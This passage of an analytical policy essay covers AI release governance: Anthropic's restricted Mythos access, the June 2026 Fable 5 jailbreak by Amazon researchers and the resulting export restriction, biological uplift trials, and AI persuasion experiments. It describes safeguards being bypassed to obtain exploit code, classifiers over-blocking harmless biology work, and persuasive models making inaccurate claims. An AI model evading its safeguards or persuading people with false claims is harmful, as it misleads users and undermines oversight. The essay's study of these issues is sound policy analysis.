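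There is less evidence about attacks. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout calls AI tools "a standard part of the attacker toolkit", according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. That suggests attackers commonly use AI, but it doesn't show how many break-ins succeeded because of it. The patch counts also don't show how many attacks Glasswing prevented, since nobody can count the attacks that would have used the flaws if they had not been patched.

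### Should more defenders have had access?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now sits on the president's science and technology council, argued that restricted access left defenders without Mythos. He thought Mythos was short of computing capacity and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was not. The Tribune's *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's model "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". He expected all the leading models, including Chinese ones, to have similar abilities within about six months. If he was right, defenders kept waiting would lose part of a short head start. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball agrees with Sacks that OpenAI's approach was more open.

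But the two companies' approaches differed less than it sounds. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 broadly with strict safeguards against hacking. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions, only to vetted defenders in a limited preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Both companies therefore restricted the most dangerous abilities, and the practical question was how many defenders each would admit.

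Defenders without access can still benefit. A hospital does not write its own operating system, so it gains more from Microsoft using the model than from using it itself. Other models can also find many flaws, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests that Anthropic mostly withheld extra skill at exploiting them, which is more useful to an attacker. Sacks's argument is more convincing for smaller companies that make medical or industrial equipment. They have their own code to check and their customers are slow to patch, so they most need an early start. Mythos Preview also raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, which would help companies with few security staff.

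A short period of restricted access seems justified, because a public release would have given attackers the model before most patches existed. The case for restriction weakens as rival models improve, because it then protects less but still holds back the defenders it excludes. Anthropic widened access in June by admitting about 150 more organisations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* reports that they covered 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare bodies. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks.

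### Who chose the defenders?

Anthropic decided which organisations got the first chance to protect themselves. UN Today objects that it did so without a government mandate, international oversight or accountability to any nation. Most of the launch partners were large American technology companies. Choosing them made sense for reaching many users quickly, but a public body might have given more weight to hospitals or to countries that rely on software from other suppliers. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

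ARI's *After Mythos* calls the company's restraint responsible but recommends independent assessment before release and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both measures would test a company's judgment that its users and safeguards are adequate. That judgment can be wrong. Just Security noted reports in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

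Anthropic was not entirely free to choose who got access. In the spring, the White House opposed its plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It expanded the programme in June after weeks of talks with the government. Officials thus influenced which defenders got help and when, but the excluded organisations had no formal way to challenge the officials' private objections.

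## What happened when a released model was restricted?

Project Glasswing kept a powerful hacking model from the public. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released a version with stronger safeguards, and the US government restricted it three days later. The case went through all five steps of the reactive cycle, although the lawsuit at the end produced no ruling.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Much of Fable's protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually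 reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and the later dispute was largely about whether anyone had got beyond it.

The US officials who helped to test Fable 5 also approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But officials had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The order called for a voluntary testing programme, which did not exist yet, as Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional. Anthropic therefore had no formal way to get an approval it could rely on.

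### Three days from release to restriction

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. No agency had the job of receiving reports of such findings. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

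Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what followed. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An official said that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns and claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The company's source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, but the company's source said it never refused to fix anything.

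At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

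The letter still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Login checks would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that businesses had built the models into their own software, where a foreign employee might use them without an Anthropic account.

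### Eighteen days to reverse it

That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than the safeguards.

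The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the original safeguards, which its secretary had considered too weak.

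Anthropic accepted three terms, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from Lutnick's letter:

- It would look for security risks and deal with them proactively.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

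In its own announcement, Anthropic promised somewhat more. It would give government testers early access to models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. The announcement does not define "materially advance", so the company and the government could still disagree about which models the promise covers.

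### Is using a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, normally publishes rules about which goods and technologies need a licence. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

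Lutnick cited two legal bases. One, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported capabilities give some factual basis for this concern. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using the rule, as was done here, to restrict people from every country, whatever they use the item for.

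The other basis, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. They also asked what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the restriction. S&P Global reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later maintained that it needed no interagency review.

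Both bases also depend on the claim that Anthropic was exporting something. The department had never before treated a model as controlled technology. The Biden administration had written a rule to control model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. The department had also never treated remote use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

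The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreign user's question releases the model's technology, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. However, the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The possibility of distillation therefore seems a weak reason to treat every answer as a release.

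The law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives the government a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. Rozenshtein reasons that some of a model's answers could therefore be exports themselves. This argument works for an answer that contains a usable attack, but not for one that contains a draft contract. To block all foreign access on this ground, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written after Bloomberg published the letter, points out that the letter targets the models themselves and does not mention particular answers.

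The department's authority looks strongest over foreign employees who can access the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Its authority over ordinary users is much more doubtful. However, some of the foreign employees may have been best able to fix the safeguards.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. The company sued the US in federal court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*.

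Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", like books and films, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick cited, so this was probably not Legion's best argument.

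The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, links the dismissal to the return of access. No court ruled on the merits, so the department can still claim the same power over the next model. A restriction that lasts only a few weeks may end before any judge can examine it, even though it has already harmed customers.

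### Emergency, overreaction or leverage?

The administration's defenders describe the order as a last resort. Anthropic had warned that Mythos could be dangerous, and a company both sides trusted then reported that people could get around the safeguards on the public version. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If they had, officials were right not to wait until Monday. But the government has not published evidence that the jailbreak went that far.

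Anthropic's tests suggest that removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help from weaker models that were still available. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others had a similar view. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the abilities Amazon described were, "by all accounts", not cutting-edge. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and considered them normal defensive work.

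According to CyberScoop, officials took Amazon's report as a sign that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow, a concern the comparison does not resolve. That worry was reasonable and justified a quick investigation, perhaps even pausing Fable 5 for a few days. It was a weaker reason to restrict Mythos 5, because the Glasswing partners already had that model with fewer safeguards and gained nothing new from a way around Fable's. The order took a defensive tool away from them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses.

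Others suspect that the government wanted to punish Anthropic or gain power over it. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Courts have issued conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's own measures, but those measures came from a different department than Lutnick's, so the rulings do not show why he acted.

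The settlement terms are some evidence against this reading. None of the reported terms concerns the military uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Most extend testing that the company already did with the government. Amodei had also argued days earlier that officials should be able to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. However, the department has the right to reimpose the licence requirement, which gives it lasting leverage over Anthropic, whatever its original motive.

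Dean Ball's explanation fits the public evidence best. He argues that officials with little technical knowledge and a strong dislike of Anthropic had to make a technical judgment about the jailbreak in little time. They could have been sincerely concerned about security and still overreacted, because they did not trust Anthropic's claim that the problem was minor.

Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have been legitimate or disproportionate, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. Americans lost access too, which supports this view, but a European hospital that depends on an American model could be harmed by such an order whatever its motive.

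### Was the response fast enough?

Reaction can prevent irreversible harm only if detection, decision and enforcement together take less time than the harm does. The government acted quickly at each step:

| Step | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Amazon found the jailbreak and warned officials | Within 3 days of release |
| Decide | Officials called Anthropic and Lutnick sent the letter | Same day |
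| Enforce | Anthropic disabled both models | Within hours |
| Reverse | The department lifted all the controls | 18 days |

This would have been fast enough for a slow crime such as fraud with reversible payments. It might have been too slow for a universal jailbreak, because a break-in can take only hours and attackers could have had up to three days to use the jailbreak. Nobody has publicly reported that anyone used Amazon's technique to cause harm.

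The conditions were also unusually favourable. A friendly company found the problem and reported it, whereas a criminal would have kept it secret. Anthropic also hosted the models, so it could disable them the same evening.

Officials decided quickly partly because they did not first establish how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic had already reported in its 12 June statement that other public models found the same flaws. CAISI could have done a basic check of that claim over the weekend while Anthropic worked on a fix. Instead, the restriction lasted six times as long as the models had been available.

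### What could earlier assessment have changed?

Fable was tested at length before launch, but Amazon found a way around some of its safeguards within three days. More testing would probably not have prevented this. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a government that treats every jailbreak found after launch as proof of a failed assessment would have to withdraw every frontier model.

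However, assessment before the launch could have prepared officials to judge what Amazon found. They could have recorded which hacking tasks other public models could already do and which only Mythos could do, then checked Amazon's results against that list on the first day. They could also have agreed with Anthropic on how to rate a jailbreak's severity.

Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only after the order. It rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added ability. It might score higher for ease of discovery, since researchers found it within days. A jailbreak that is easy to find but adds almost no ability is a reason to repair the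 model more than to recall it. It would be better for someone other than the developers to do the scoring, because developers lose money when a score leads to a recall.

Officials also had few choices between doing nothing and stopping access for every foreigner. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted evaluation process and of proportionate remedies. As a milder remedy for Fable 5, Anthropic could have sent more hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8 while training the new classifier, so most customers could have kept working.

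Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that companies will always press for quick checks before a launch. She favors assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. Officials would then have been familiar with the model behind Fable 5 before they received a call about it.

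Anthropic could also have given Amazon's researchers a week with Fable 5 before the public launch. They might well have found the same jailbreak before any customer depended on the model, when a delay would have done little harm. But a week of testing would not have caught a jailbreak that takes months to find.

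## Can biological risk be judged before anyone is harmed?

Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards in less than three weeks, and there are no public reports of harm. A repair could come too late in biology, because withdrawing a model would not stop an outbreak that someone had already used it to start.

Defences against disease also take much longer to prepare than defences against hacking. Software makers needed two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The first Covid-19 vaccines won authorisation about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that defenders may have needed only a few weeks against Mythos, whereas vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles of equipment have long lead times. A biological version of Project Glasswing would therefore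 be much less useful. Health services might need a head start of years, and rival developers would probably catch up sooner than that.

Some preparation can begin before anyone knows which pathogen to expect, because masks and disease surveillance work against many of them. An early warning about a model's abilities is therefore valuable even if the company releases the model. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if no law required developers to report dangerous biological abilities, their executives might hesitate to approach officials who had recently cut off access to Mythos.

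Officials and companies might still stop an attack while someone is preparing it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. But a company can easily miss such work when it looks like ordinary research. If monitoring fails, an attack may go unnoticed until people get sick.

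### How testers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other available tools. To measure it properly, testers need one group that does the real task with the model and another that does it without the model. Most tests leave out at least one of these groups.

The easiest tests to run involve no users. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, while experts averaged 22%. Such scores measure the model's knowledge, not what a person could do with its help. On two longer tests, in which the model plans a whole process, Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%, above the 80% that Anthropic considers notable. But a plan that looks right may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic intends to drop another automated test partly because its scoring can accept designs that would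 not work and reject some that might.

Question-based tests of biological risk are most informative when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, so its developer can clear it with little effort. If the model scores well, the developer needs a harder test.

One option is to ask experts. Anthropic had specialists develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists gave a median rating of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few experts and so much disagreement, the result depends heavily on whom the company asks.

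Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan, with a model's help, how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included a plant-disease specialist. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three teams, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise those three lacked. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team used it, so the exercise did not test that claim.

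A laboratory trial with a control group comes closest to measuring uplift, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

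The participants had five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Their main question, registered in advance, was how many participants would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

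Four people with AI did so, compared with five people without it:

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells (all participants) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells (those who attended at least 35 sessions) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
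| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The confidence interval for the main result ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it, so the trial did not show that AI is useless to novices. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

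The other results mostly favour AI. No task showed a significant difference among all participants, but the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. It also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with AI than without it. They then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task, though an improvement of more than 2.6-fold was unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

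The participants' experience helps explain why the models did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

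### What the trial implies for later models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial.

Models have improved greatly since then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Fable 5 can beat experts at some biology tasks, and that Anthropic found in its own tests that the model could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". The null result is therefore weak evidence that a 2026 model is safe, though the trial still gives good reason to doubt that high test scores translate directly into laboratory success.

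The trial could also have overestimated or underestimated the real danger. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could take longer and learn to use the models better.

More recent evidence comes from exercises that lacked random assignment and tested experts' plans rather than novices' laboratory work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude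 Opus 5.5. But no submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The models seem to save experts a lot of time without yet giving them plans that would work.

### Acting before proof

A developer that waits for a laboratory trial may release several new models before the results arrive. Anthropic decided not to wait when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards apply. The policy requires those safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

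Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the question tests, expert reviews and uplift trials the company used to assess Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons, so it released Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

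Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers that check questions and answers as people use the model, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it hard to copy such large files unnoticed. The protections against misuse are meant to stop a model from guiding someone through a long process, so they are not designed to block every commonly available fact.

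Anthropic had begun preparing these measures before it needed them, and it could remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was less capable than the company feared. This made a mistaken precaution fairly easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

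Precautions work only if companies keep them on. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with its contractors over 11 months. The company disclosed this itself in August 2026, but an outside inspector might have found the gap sooner.

### The two biological thresholds

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

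- **CB-1**, the lower threshold, concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2**, the higher threshold, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop one.

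The trial by Hong and colleagues is mainly relevant to CB-1, because its participants had roughly the training that CB-1 describes. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2.

Anthropic treats its recent frontier models as having crossed CB-1, though it is not certain that they have. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, which reviewers found weak at producing new ideas and too optimistic about its plans. The model also sometimes misrepresented earlier research in ways that only someone who knew the field would notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that several of these weaknesses remained, so the company again applied CB-1 but not CB-2.

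Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the decision. He also doubts that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That doubt is reasonable, because Anthropic found that better prompts and tools partly overcame the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1. Someone could therefore get more dangerous help from a model after the company had cleared it.

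Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors" with novel weapons. It now covers models that can replace scarce experts, which is harder to do. He considers the change a weakening, while Anthropic called it a clarification. It may have affected the result for Mythos 5, since Anthropic thought that model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. The practical effect was limited because Anthropic expanded the model's biological safeguards anyway. Still, the threshold is a weak commitment because Anthropic can rewrite it.

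### The cost to legitimate research

Safeguards against biological misuse also block useful work, because useful work can look very similar to misuse. Constantin gives the example of a live vaccine, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxin in snake venom.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist would have triggered them far more often. Users complained that harmless requests triggered them, and some sessions stopped mid-task.

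In August, the company rewrote its classifier's rules and cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. It still restricted dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the requests it had diverted at launch were therefore harmless by its own later standard. The original rules hindered harmless work, but the company loosened them after only about two months.

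Staged access is better than a general block for researchers who need the restricted abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos. This should help established laboratories, but it may help independent researchers less, since they may find it harder to show that their work is legitimate.

### Laboratory skill and materials

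Another objection is that most would-be attackers lack materials and practical skill more than information. The trial supports this, because about 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the central tasks even in a stocked laboratory.

But some people already have the skill. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September may have needed only the model's knowledge, and a trial with novices cannot measure how much that knowledge would have helped them. The difficulty of obtaining materials is a good reason to control them, for instance by screening DNA orders, but such controls can fail too.

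Even modest uplift can matter when the possible harm is very large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a biological attack that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If AI made an attack 1.4 times as likely, roughly the improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, the expected harm would rise by $4 billion a year. The true effect on an attack could be much smaller, since the interval around their estimate includes no effect, or much larger with today's models. With these figures, a government could justify spending a good deal on safeguards, even though nearly everyone who tried to make a weapon would still fail.

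## Can a model's power to persuade be assessed before release?

Testers can measure persuasion more directly than biological uplift, because they can run the real experiment without harming anyone. They ask people for an opinion, let them talk to a model, and ask again. But the result is much harder to use in a release decision, because each conversation has only a small effect and no single conversation gives officials a reason to recall the model.

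The ability to persuade also helps a model teach, or convince a patient to take a medicine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and others in which it persuaded people to reject them. Much political persuasion is lawful speech even when misleading, which limits what a government can order a company to suppress.

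### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group.

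Training a model with ten times the computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving it personal details about the participant added less than half a point, although many people had expected model size and personal targeting to matter most. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. As with the two versions of Mythos Preview, a test of the earlier version would have underestimated the later one.

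The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A release rule that covered only frontier models would not apply to this smaller model.

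Instructions also affected how persuasive models were. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, were less persuasive than those told only to persuade.

But the models' factual claims were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims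 but was no more persuasive. Filtering out false claims would therefore make a model more accurate but not necessarily less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive, though only in writing, where it can produce evidence faster than anyone can type. A capability threshold set at the level of the best human persuaders would be of little use now, because models have already passed it.

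### Survey answers and votes

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

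*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) highlights that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This figure measures how far their preferences shifted, not how many of them changed their vote. Someone who moves from 90 to 86 still prefers Trump by a wide margin.

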